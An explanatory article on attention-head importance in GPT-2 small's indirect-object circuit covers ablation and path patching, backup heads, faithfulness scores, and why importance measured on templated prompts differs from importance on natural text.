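# Attention head importance on templated prompts and on naturally occurring text

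## Attention heads, ablation and the indirect-object task

An attention head is a unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It moves information from earlier positions in a text to the position the model is currently processing. Even a small language model has more than a hundred heads, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, want to know what each one does. A common method is to pick one narrow task, write a few sentence templates for it, fill them with random names and objects, and then disable heads to see which ones the model's performance on the task depends on. Researchers usually name an important head after its role in the task.

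Language models rarely process sentences like those in the indirect-object task outside the laboratory. The same heads also run on news, code, recipes and forum arguments, so researchers have measured them on natural text, meaning text that people wrote for some purpose other than testing a model. These measurements agree with those from templated prompts only some of the time.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the best-known set of named heads. These heads are in GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters and 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The model is tiny by 2026 standards, but researchers still return to it because they already know so much about its parts. "Head 9.6" means layer 9, head 6, counting from 0.

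### What a head reads and writes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small), and each layer adds another vector to it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that every layer reads from and adds to.

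A layer's attention heads move information from one token position to another, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Comparing two words in a sentence therefore requires an attention head.

Two matrices describe what a head does. The QK matrix (for "query" and "key") determines where the head reads. Leaving aside some scaling, the head computes a score for the current position *i* and each position *j* up to that point, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

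$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j\right)$$

Here *x* stands for the vector in the residual stream. The current position supplies the query and the position under comparison supplies the key. If one weight is close to 1, the head reads almost entirely from that position, and researchers say that the head attends to it. The OV matrix (for "output" and "value") determines what the head writes, given where it reads:

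$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

An attention head can copy people's names if its QK matrix gives high scores to names and its OV matrix turns the vector for any name into one that favours the same name as the next token. In a sentence containing "Mary", this head would attend to "Mary" and make "Mary" more likely as the next token. This kind of copying is very common. Elhage and colleagues found that ten of the twelve heads in a one-layer model copied to a significant degree.

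The outputs of the heads add up, so one can ask how much any single head contributed to the total. But later heads take that total as input, so an early head can change what a later head attends to without directly favouring one answer over another. This happens a lot in the indirect-object task.

After the last layer the model converts the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries. These scores are the logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. Researchers derive two measures of success from them:

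- The *loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If disabling a head halves that probability, the loss rises by 0.69 nats.
- The *logit difference* is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of one chosen wrong answer. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, so a logit difference of 3.56 makes the right answer about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

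The loss can be computed on any text, because every text has a next token. The logit difference requires someone to choose a wrong answer, which is easy on a template but often hard on a newspaper article. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out an advantage of logits, however: most effects of interventions add up in them, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. The logit difference also cancels out anything that raises both candidates equally, so on a task with two names it measures which name the model favours, not how likely the model is to produce a name at all.

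### Ablation and path patching

Ablating a head means replacing its output with something less informative and seeing what the model loses. The choice of replacement matters. Suppose the model is processing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and one head's output at the last token carries two pieces of information, that a name comes next and that the name is Mary.

*Zero ablation* replaces the output with a vector of zeros. This removes both pieces of information. It also removes the head's average output, which later layers may depend on as a kind of constant. If one number in that output is near 10 on almost all text, setting it to 0 gives the later layers an input unlike anything in training. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and attributed the noise to this effect.

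*Mean ablation* replaces a head's output with its average over a set of inputs called the reference distribution. If the reference sentences also break off just before a name, the average still contains the information that a name comes next, but not that the name is Mary.

*Resample ablation* replaces a head's output with its output on one other input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for" as an example of such an input. The replacement would still carry the information that a name comes next, but the name would come from this sentence.

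Miller and colleagues state that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve whatever is constant across them. The choice of those inputs therefore affects what the experiment measures. Mean ablation runs the model with an averaged activation, whereas resample ablation averages the effects of many separate replacements. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how models compensate for damage, calls resampling probably the most principled option, since every replacement is an activation that really occurs. An average need not correspond to any real input.

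Whatever the replacement, researchers score the head by how much the chosen measure changes. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), for instance, the ablation score is the difference between the loss before and after ablation.

Ordinary ablation changes what every later component receives from the head. If ablating head 8.10 hurts the model, the damage might run through head 9.9, through some other head, or straight to the logits. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes. To measure how much head 8.10 matters through the query of head 9.9, the procedure goes like this:

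1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a sentence with three unrelated names, and store the outputs of all heads from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, with 8.10's output taken from the other sentence and every other head frozen at its original output. The MLPs recompute as usual. Record the query that 9.9 would have had.
3. Run the original sentence one last time, insert only that recorded query into 9.9, and let everything after it recompute normally.

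The drop in logit difference in the last run measures how much head 8.10 affects the answer through that one route. Wang and colleagues averaged each such measurement over more than 200 sentence pairs. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later developed the technique into a general formalism for claims about which parts of a model are responsible for a behaviour.

### The task and the 26 heads

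The indirect-object task (indirect object identification, or IOI) is to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The correct answer is "Mary", who receives the drink, not "John", the subject, whose name appears twice.

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates. A typical one is "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". The names came from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from hand-made lists of 20 common words. Every filler was exactly one token long so that positions lined up across sentences. Each template also had a version with the two opening names swapped, so the right answer was sometimes the first name in the sentence and sometimes the second.

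Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to other continuations. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* tested all 9 million fillings of the templates in one of the two name orders and found that the model fails for a noticeable fraction of the names, including "Lisa".

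A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any that occur twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small does something close to this with a circuit of 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out one behaviour. The position and attention columns below refer to the example sentence.

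| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it occurred before |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | record which token came just before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | produce the same signal as the duplicate token heads by another route |
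| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | copy names when the name movers are missing |

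(The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the website of the ICLR conference gives 28 heads. The full paper lists 26.)

### One sentence through the circuit

The researchers worked backwards from the logits, but the circuit is easier to follow in the order in which the model runs it.

Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and write a signal that the token has occurred before. Induction heads reach the same result indirectly. Previous token heads have already recorded at "went" that the preceding token was "John", and the induction heads, running at the second "John", match that record and attend to "went". On most accounts, an induction head would then raise the probability of "went" as the next token, because "went" followed "John" last time. In this circuit, the heads' output instead points to where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues said they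 did not work out how the output encodes this pointer.

At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51 and copy the signal from there. The signal enters the queries of the name mover heads and lowers their attention to "John".

The signal from the S-inhibition heads could contain the name "John", the position of the first "John", or both. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. With random names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the name kept but the positions of "Mary" and "John" exchanged, it fell to −0.99, which means the model favoured the wrong answer. With both reversed, it fell to −3.16. The results fit a sum in which position contributes 2.31 and the name 0.99, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference.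 Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name, and the heads mostly transmit something like "avoid the name at that position".

In the last step, the name mover heads attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy the name to the output. Wang and colleagues gave three pieces of evidence that the heads copy. When path patching replaced what one of these heads sends directly to the logits, the logit difference dropped sharply. The more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. When the researchers passed the vectors for many names through each head's OV matrix alone, the same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This last test does not depend on the sentence around the name, so it is slightly better evidence of what the head does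 in general, although it covers only names.

Path patching gave the opposite result for heads 10.7 and 11.10, where replacing their direct contribution increased the logit difference. These heads attend to names, as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that training produces these negative name mover heads because they hedge the model's predictions, which limits the loss when the model is wrong. Later researchers described this behaviour as part of a broader role, copy suppression.

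### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name mover heads together. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail at the task.

Other heads had compensated for the loss. Several that had barely affected the answer before now pushed strongly towards the right name. The negative name movers became less negative, and 10.7 began to contribute positively. Among the heads that took over, Wang and colleagues classed eight as backup name mover heads because they belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they described as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers even when no heads are ablated. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against it.

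Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that it comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, but they had not tested the idea. The question is still open, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses heads 9.6 and 9.9 as an outside test of its own account of self-repair. Self-repair makes it harder to measure a head's importance by ablation, because the name movers clearly supply the answer in the intact model, yet ablating them has almost no effect on performance.

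### The 87% figure

To check the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues kept each of its 26 heads working only at the token positions where the circuit uses it, and mean-ablated every other combination of head and position. They computed the averages over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, and left the MLPs intact. The circuit used 1.1% of all the combinations of head and position, and its logit difference was about 3.10, or 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. The circuit therefore keeps 87% of the logit difference, and this is its *faithfulness*.

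The 87% figure describes an average score. It does not mean that the circuit matches the model on 87% of sentences, or that the 26 heads account for 87% of what GPT-2 small does with names. Miller and colleagues recomputed the figure with small changes of method. It fell when they used resample ablation instead of mean ablation. When they ablated connections between components, which is closer to how Wang and colleagues had drawn the circuit, the median rose well above 100%. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely around the average.

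Wang and colleagues had themselves found a weakness in their circuit. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should reduce the performance of both about equally. This was true for most sets of heads, but an automated search found mixed sets whose removal left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart in logit difference, nearly as large as the original score.

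*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some of what the circuit misses lies in the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences that the model answers correctly, but reproduced only 15.2% of its errors. In a follow-up on fresh sentences, restoring 63 omitted combinations of head and position raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, with almost no loss of agreement on the correct answers. Heads outside the circuit therefore do affect the answer, even on the templates that defined the circuit. Because they do so on the small number of sentences where the model fails, their effect hardly shows in an average over all sentences.

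The number of heads found also depends on the test. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, when replaced with those from another prompt, reliably make the model give that prompt's answer. In GPT-2 small, the smallest such set has three heads. In each of five models with the same design but different random starting points, two heads were enough, although all six models were at least 98.9% accurate. A list of important heads therefore applies to one trained model and one experiment, and other models that do the task equally well may distribute it across their heads differently.

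All of these results come from sentences about two people at a shop, a school or some similar place, one of whom gives the other something or speaks to them. Wang and colleagues also fed the model sequences of random tokens, each repeated once. Most of the name movers and backup heads helped to predict the next token of the repetition, and the negative name movers worked against that prediction, even though such sequences are not about names. Duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 still attended to earlier copies of the current token, as their label suggests, but head 0.10, from the same class, did not. On OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, head 0.10 attended mostly to the current token, and to an earlier copy when the token was a repeated name. These were short checks in an appendix, but they raise the question of what every head in the table does on other text, since each was named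 for its behavior on a handful of sentence patterns.

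## What an importance score on templated prompts measures

"Head 9.6 is important" is an incomplete statement. An importance score depends on four things: the head, the texts on which researchers test it, the output they put in place of the head's own, and the quantity they measure. As a formula:

$$I(h; D, r, m) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,m(x \mid h \leftarrow r) - m(x)\,\right]$$

Here *h* is the head, *D* the distribution of input texts, *r* the replacement output and *m* the metric. The first term in the brackets is the metric when the model runs with *r* in place of the head's output, and the second is the metric for the intact model. The symbol in front of the brackets means an average over texts from *D*. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines importance this way for any model component, from a single neuron to a whole layer.

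If the metric is the loss and the type of replacement stays fixed, there is a shorter version:

$$I(h; D) = \text{average over } D \text{ of } \left[\text{loss with } h \text{ ablated} - \text{loss of the intact model}\right]$$

A score of 0.1 means the model's loss is 0.1 nats higher on average without the head. A negative score means the model predicts better without it. The signs are reversed for the logit difference, because a higher logit difference, unlike a higher loss, means a better prediction.

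When researchers move from templates to natural text, all four arguments usually change at once:

| Argument | On templated prompts | On natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Head | often one head at one token position | usually one head at every position |
| Input distribution | fillings of a few sentence patterns | passages from a corpus |
| Replacement output | the head's output on a matched sentence, or its average over such sentences | zero, an average over the corpus, or the output on an unrelated passage |
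| Metric | usually the logit difference at the last token | usually the loss at every token |

The unit being scored also differs slightly between the two columns. In the indirect-object circuit, the unit is a head at one position, so head 9.6 belongs to the circuit at the final "to" but not at "store". This works because the final "to" has the same role in every templated sentence, whereas positions in a news article have no fixed role. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) therefore averages a component's effect separately at each position on templates, but on other text it first adds up the component's effects over all positions and then averages over examples. Its components are directions that a sparse autoencoder (a trained model that splits activations into many simpler parts) finds inside a language model, but the same problem applies to heads.

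Ablating a head involves further choices. Miller and colleagues count six, including whether to destroy a signal or restore it. The formula above covers only destruction. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero. But if researchers start from a prompt that lacks the answer and restore one head's original output, the answer comes back, so both heads score high. *How to use and interpret activation patching* points out that the reverse happens when two heads have to work together: removing either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

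### Logit difference and loss

On the indirect-object task, researchers can calculate both the logit difference and the loss, and the two have an exact relationship. Write Δ for the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Then the loss, when "Mary" is the next token, is

$$-\log P(\text{Mary}) = -\log P(\text{Mary or John}) + \log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta}\right)$$

The first term is the loss from uncertainty about whether either of these two names comes next. The second is the loss from uncertainty about which of the two it is, and the logit difference affects only this second term.

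On this task, GPT-2 small averages a logit difference of 3.56 and a probability of 49% for the right name. If a single sentence had these values, the first term would be about 0.69 nats and the second about 0.03. Nearly all of the model's remaining loss on "Mary" would therefore come from the probability it gives to words other than "Mary" and "John".

The two metrics can therefore rank heads in opposite orders. If ablating one head lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to 2.56, which would be a large effect in a study of this circuit, the loss rises by only about 0.05 nats. If ablating another head halves the probability of both names, the loss rises by 0.69 nats and the logit difference does not change. How much the loss rises for a given drop in the logit difference also depends on the starting value. A fall from 0.5 to −0.5 adds 0.5 nats, about ten times as much as the fall from 3.56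 to 2.56.

Other metrics disagree in similar ways. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports patching MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family, to find where the model recalls facts. The last token of the subject's name looked more important with probability as the metric than with logit difference.

The logit difference is undefined on most natural text because the text doesn't specify a wrong answer to compare with the correct one. For example, if an article continues "The committee postponed the vote until" with "Thursday", the wrong answer could be "Friday", "next", "after" or "the". Comparing "Thursday" with "Friday" tests whether a head helps with the day of the week, whereas comparing it with "after" tests something closer to grammar. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, suggests using the negative logit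 of the correct continuation when there is no clear wrong one. The loss is another option and needs only the text.

A third option is to compare the model's whole output before and after ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, when there is no particular task to measure. Li and Janson likewise score an ablated model against the intact model's predictions instead of the true answers. With this kind of divergence, no head can have a negative score, because any change to the output counts as damage. The negative name mover heads, which lower the logit difference on the indirect-object task, would be scored as important.

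Some natural questions, such as those in multiple-choice exams, also have wrong answers to compare against, but scores developed on templates can still be misleading there. One common score subtracts the model's performance on an altered prompt from the circuit's performance, then divides the result by the gap between the model's performance on the original and altered prompts. Wu and Barez (2026) tried this in *Query Circuits* on exam questions with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. On one question the model scored −0.04 on the original and −0.16 on the altered version, while a candidate circuit scored 0.10. Because the gap was only 0.12, the circuit's computed recovery was about 215% of the model's performance. The gap is large on the indirect-object task, so the same formula usually gives sensible values there.

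### The three-name sentences

Wang and colleagues chose their reference distribution with some care, and their reasons show what the resulting scores measure. They call the distribution of ordinary indirect-object sentences p_IOI and the reference distribution p_ABC. Both use the same templates, but p_ABC has three unrelated names:

- p_IOI: "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"
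- p_ABC: "After Alice and Bob went to the school, Carol gave a book to"

A head's average output over the p_ABC sentences from this template contains information about their shared grammar and that a name comes next. It doesn't contain information about which name, or, because no name occurs twice in a sentence, about whether a name is a repeat.

Averaging over p_IOI would have removed too little. All of its sentences repeat a name, so the average would still have carried the information that one of the names is repeated, and a head whose function is to send that information would have looked unimportant. Wang and colleagues also averaged only within each template. The same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another, so averaging across templates would have removed grammatical information as well, and heads that carry it would have looked important for the task.

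This can be put more precisely. For a sentence *x* from a template *T*, split the head's output into two parts:

$$h(x) = c_T + v(x)$$

Here *c* is the head's average output over the p_ABC versions of the template, and *v* is what this sentence adds to that average. Mean ablation replaces the output with *c*, so it removes only *v*.

A head might do nothing on these sentences except signal that a name comes next. Its output is about the same on every sentence of a template, whether or not a name repeats, so *v* and the head's score are both close to zero, whichever metric the researchers use. Even if *v* were large, the logit difference would give the head a score near zero, because the head raises "Mary" and "John" equally. On the template, two of the four arguments are therefore each enough to keep this head's score near zero.

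On a web corpus, the head's average output mostly reflects positions where the next word is not a name, so mean ablation removes the signal and the loss rises wherever a name follows. The same head could therefore score zero in a study of templated prompts and well above zero in a study of web text, even if neither study contained a mistake.

### Corrupted prompts

Researchers who take the replacement from a single prompt face the same choice. They call this prompt the corrupted prompt, and its differences from the original determine what the score can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* lists several options for the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", including these:

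| Names in the corrupted prompt | What the experiment traces |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | the name of the indirect object and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | the name of the indirect object, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | features specific to the task, such as whether a name repeats at all |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all the relevant components |

Two experiments by Wang and colleagues show that a head's measured importance can depend heavily on which sentences supply the replacement outputs. They replaced the outputs of the duplicate token heads and induction heads with outputs from other sentences. When the names in those sentences were in different positions, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. When the sentences had different names in the same positions, it was less than 8% as large.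 The duplicate token and induction heads send information about where the first "John" is. That information was still correct in the second experiment, so someone who ran only that one would conclude that the heads hardly matter.

Wu and Barez make the same point about exam questions. Their corrupted prompt keeps the four options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The connection between the question and the options exists only in the original prompt, so the circuit they recover shows how the model makes that connection. MIB, an existing benchmark for interpretability methods, instead keeps the question and changes the option labels from letters to numbers. According to Wu and Barez, the resulting circuits mainly contain connections that match options to labels, and little of the reasoning or factual recall behind the answer. The corrupted prompt therefore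 determines which function the circuit shows, even when the original question is the same. They infer this from the design of the prompts and don't count the components that the two kinds of circuit share, so it's unclear how different the circuits would be in practice.

The choice of corruption can also have a mild effect. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports a search for the components of ESM-3, a protein language model, that detect repeated stretches in a protein sequence. Several ways of corrupting the sequence led to a shared core of components, and the choice of corruption affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism. This is likely because all of these corruptions disturb the repeat. MIB's new labels and Wu and Barez's generic question, by contrast, disturb different things.

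### Replacement outputs on natural text

A matched prompt is easy to write for a template but often hard for other text. Li and Janson note that the method needs two prompts that share nearly all their tokens, and that for some behaviours, especially general ones, such a pair may be difficult or impossible to construct. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) still builds each corrupted prompt with a small, task-specific change that preserves the number of tokens, and it is hard to say what that change would be for the sentence about the committee.

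On natural text, researchers therefore fall back on replacement values that don't require a paired prompt. Marks and colleagues set a component to zero when they have only one input. Mueller mentions using the component's average over a sample of general text, and notes that researchers generally regard zero as unprincipled unless the component's value is normally zero.

Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm from these replacements. *Deletion* is the loss of the information about the text that the head was passing to later layers. *Spoofing* is the harm from the information the replacement passes instead. If the replacement output comes from a sentence about Gary, later layers receive evidence for Gary, which may be worse than no evidence. Li and Janson want importance to measure deletion alone, so they propose *optimal ablation*, which replaces the head's output with whichever constant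 vector damages the model's predictions least. This reduces spoofing as far as a constant can, though it may not eliminate it.

They compared six replacements on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the same indirect-object sentences and the same metric throughout. For the median component, the score from optimal ablation was this share of the score from each other method:

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's score as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with matched-prompt scores |
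|---|---|---|
| Output on a matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Average over matched prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Average over the task's sentences | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Output on another of the task's sentences | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |

Zero ablation thus gives much larger scores than a matched prompt and ranks the components in a noticeably different order. If a study scores a head with matched prompts on templates and with zero ablation on a corpus, the head could look far more important on the corpus even if it does the same thing on both. A fair comparison changes only the text and keeps the replacement method and the metric the same.

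### From one pattern to a whole corpus

Assume now that the replacement and the metric, the loss, do stay the same. Take a corpus *C* with *N* token positions, and some pattern that occurs at a fraction *p* of them. The pattern might be a point where the text is about to name one of two people it has already mentioned. Let *d* be the rise in loss at one position when the head is ablated. The average rise over the corpus splits into two sums:

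$$I(h; C) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{present}} d + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{absent}} d$$

The first sum has *pN* terms, so it equals *pN* times the average rise where the pattern is present. The second has (1 − *p*)*N* terms. Therefore

$$I(h; C) = p \times I(h; \text{pattern present}) + (1 - p) \times I(h; \text{pattern absent})$$

The left-hand side is the head's *corpus-wide importance*. The quantity *I*(*h*; pattern present) is its *conditional importance* for that pattern.

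Here is an example with invented numbers. Head A raises the probability of the right name so effectively that ablating it costs 0.8 nats wherever the pattern occurs. That is a large effect, because it cuts the probability of the right token by more than half. But the pattern occurs at only 1 token in 5,000, so it contributes

$$0.8 \times \frac{1}{5000} = 0.00016 \text{ nats}$$

to the average loss. Head B has no effect on the template at all, but helps a little with many ordinary predictions, say by 0.1 nats at one token in ten. Its corpus-wide importance is 0.01 nats, more than 60 times the contribution that head A makes through its pattern.

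Head B is not necessarily 60 times as important as head A, because the figure of 0.00016 covers only the first term of the decomposition, and the second can't be measured on the template. Suppose head A also helps by 0.001 nats on average at all the other tokens, an effect far too small to notice in any single sentence. Its corpus-wide importance would then be about 0.00116 nats, and about 86% of it would come from text without the pattern. In general, most of the head's corpus-wide importance comes from other tokens if its average effect on them is greater than about one five-thousandth of its effect on the pattern. The second term can also be negative, if the head hurts more predictions than it helps.

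The corpus-wide number also has limitations. A value of 0.01 nats could come from a small effect at nearly every token, as with heads that are active on almost any input, or from a very large effect at a few tokens. The number can also be near zero because a head greatly improves predictions in some places and greatly worsens them in others. It also depends on the corpus. If the same pattern occurred at 1 token in 500 in a collection of short stories, its contribution would be ten times larger, even though the model was the same.

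The right measure of a head's importance depends on the question. Corpus-wide importance is the relevant measure for finding which heads could be deleted with the least damage to the model's average predictions. To explain how the model picks the right name, conditional importance is more useful, however rare the pattern is. Averaging over a corpus would also be a poor way to discover head A, because a sample of 10,000 tokens would contain the pattern only about twice.

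A high conditional score also does not show that the head is specialised for the pattern, because that requires a comparison with other text. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) made this comparison for whole circuits, using six tasks and five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For most tasks, ablating the task's own circuit hurt accuracy more than ablating a random set of components of the same size and type. But ablating another task's circuit did about as much harm. The average difference between ablating a task's own circuit and another task's was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Much of the overlap came from MLPs that appeared in nearly every circuit, so this is only indirect evidence about heads. Still, the few heads shared by Llama-3.2-3B's circuits had general-purpose roles.

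### Template scores and the same pattern in natural text

A template score is an average over sentences that researchers wrote, whereas the conditional importance in the decomposition, *I*(*h*; pattern present), is an average over the places where the pattern occurs in a corpus. The two are equal if the head's effect is the same at every occurrence or if the differences cancel out. There is no general reason to expect either, so a template score can't be assumed to give the value of *I*(*h*; pattern present). *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that even a change of template can change the circuit for the same task.

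A head's importance can differ between templated prompts and natural text partly because of context. An indirect-object prompt is a sentence or two long, and each name in it is a single token. In a novel, the same construction may follow ten pages about Mary, with her name in every other paragraph. Other heads could then predict "Mary" from those earlier mentions, and ablating a name mover head might have little effect. But if the scene has six characters instead of two, predicting the right name might depend more heavily on that head.

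Templated prompts and natural text also differ in what counts as an occurrence. Every template is designed so that the right answer is the other person's name. In natural text, "John gave a drink to" may continue with "Mary", but also with "the", "his" or "everyone". If researchers collect only the cases where the name follows, they select those in which a head that promotes names is bound to look helpful. Collecting every case with a suitable context also includes those in which the head promoted a name that didn't follow.

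Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the name follows half the time, and that the head lowers the loss by 0.8 nats when it does and raises it by 0.3 nats when it does not. For the same head and corpus, the first way of collecting cases gives a conditional importance of 0.8 nats, and the second gives 0.25 nats.

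## Whether a head keeps its role when the task is reworded

Rewording the task is the smallest change from a set of templates. Researchers can keep the same metric and the same kind of replacement output, so they test only the effect of the sentences.

### Sentences that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues proposed that the indirect-object circuit crosses out any repeated name and gives the one that remains. This procedure fails if "Mary was happy" comes between "When John and Mary went to the store" and "John gave a drink to", because both names then occur twice and neither remains. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences of this kind, the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of sentences on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. A large drop is what one would expect if the model crosses out repeats. But the model still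 got more than three quarters of the sentences right, whereas a procedure that crossed out both names would do no better than chance.

The effect was much smaller in an informal experiment posted on a forum in 2026. The experiment compared sentences like "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with versions that said "Cedar Park" instead of "Mary Park". Across 128 pairs, the extra "Mary" lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference by 0.23 on average, about a tenth of the drop that Wang and colleagues saw. Accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.5%. The standard deviation between pairs was 0.84, so in many pairs the extra "Mary" probably made no difference or even helped.

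The two experiments measure different things. Adding "Mary was happy" repeats the name, but it also makes the text longer and makes Mary the subject of the latest statement. Any of these could lower the score relative to an ordinary sentence. Replacing "Cedar" with "Mary" changes only one word, so it isolates the effect of repeating the name better. But "Mary" in "Mary Park" is part of a place name, not a second mention of the person, so the figure of 0.23 may underestimate the effect of actually mentioning her again.

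The forum experiment also recorded where the heads attended. At the "Mary" of "Mary Park", the duplicate token heads attended back to the first "Mary" with a weight of about 0.55, so they detected the repeat. The S-inhibition heads still mostly attended to the second "John". This suggests that detecting a repeated name isn't enough to suppress it. But the author did no patching, so the experiment doesn't show whether the signal about "Mary" failed to reach the S-inhibition heads or reached them and had little effect.

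### The same heads with more connections

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, did use patching. They tested GPT-2 small on 200 prompts of each of three kinds: ordinary indirect-object sentences, sentences that mention Mary twice, and sentences that mention her three times ("Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench."). They also ran the 26-head circuit by itself, with everything outside it mean-ablated. These are the logit differences:

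| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

A logit difference of 2.12 makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John". Wang and colleagues found a difference of 1.23 on very similar sentences, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the exact templates.

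The original circuit does better than the whole model when "Mary" repeats, and with three mentions its faithfulness is 259%. This is surprising because the procedure it is supposed to carry out should fail in that case.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. On ordinary sentences only "John" repeats, so the original circuit's only connections into the duplicate token heads come from the second "John". Testing the circuit means ablating all other connections, including any that would carry the information that "Mary" also repeats, which is what makes the new sentences hard. With only "John" marked as a repeat, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John", and the circuit gives the right answer. In the intact model, for example, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit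 it attends more than twice as much to "John". Nainani and colleagues call this effect "S2 hacking", after the usual label for the second mention of the subject. It is an artefact of the test and doesn't explain how the intact model handles the new sentences.

A repeat of the circuit search on the new sentences, which mention "Mary" two or three times, used the same path patching method and found all 26 heads in the same classes. No other head had a large enough direct effect to count as a new name mover. All 110 connections in the original circuit remained. The circuit for two mentions of "Mary" needed 10 more, and the circuit for three mentions needed 20 more. The added connections carry information about the repeated "Mary" to the duplicate token heads and previous token heads.

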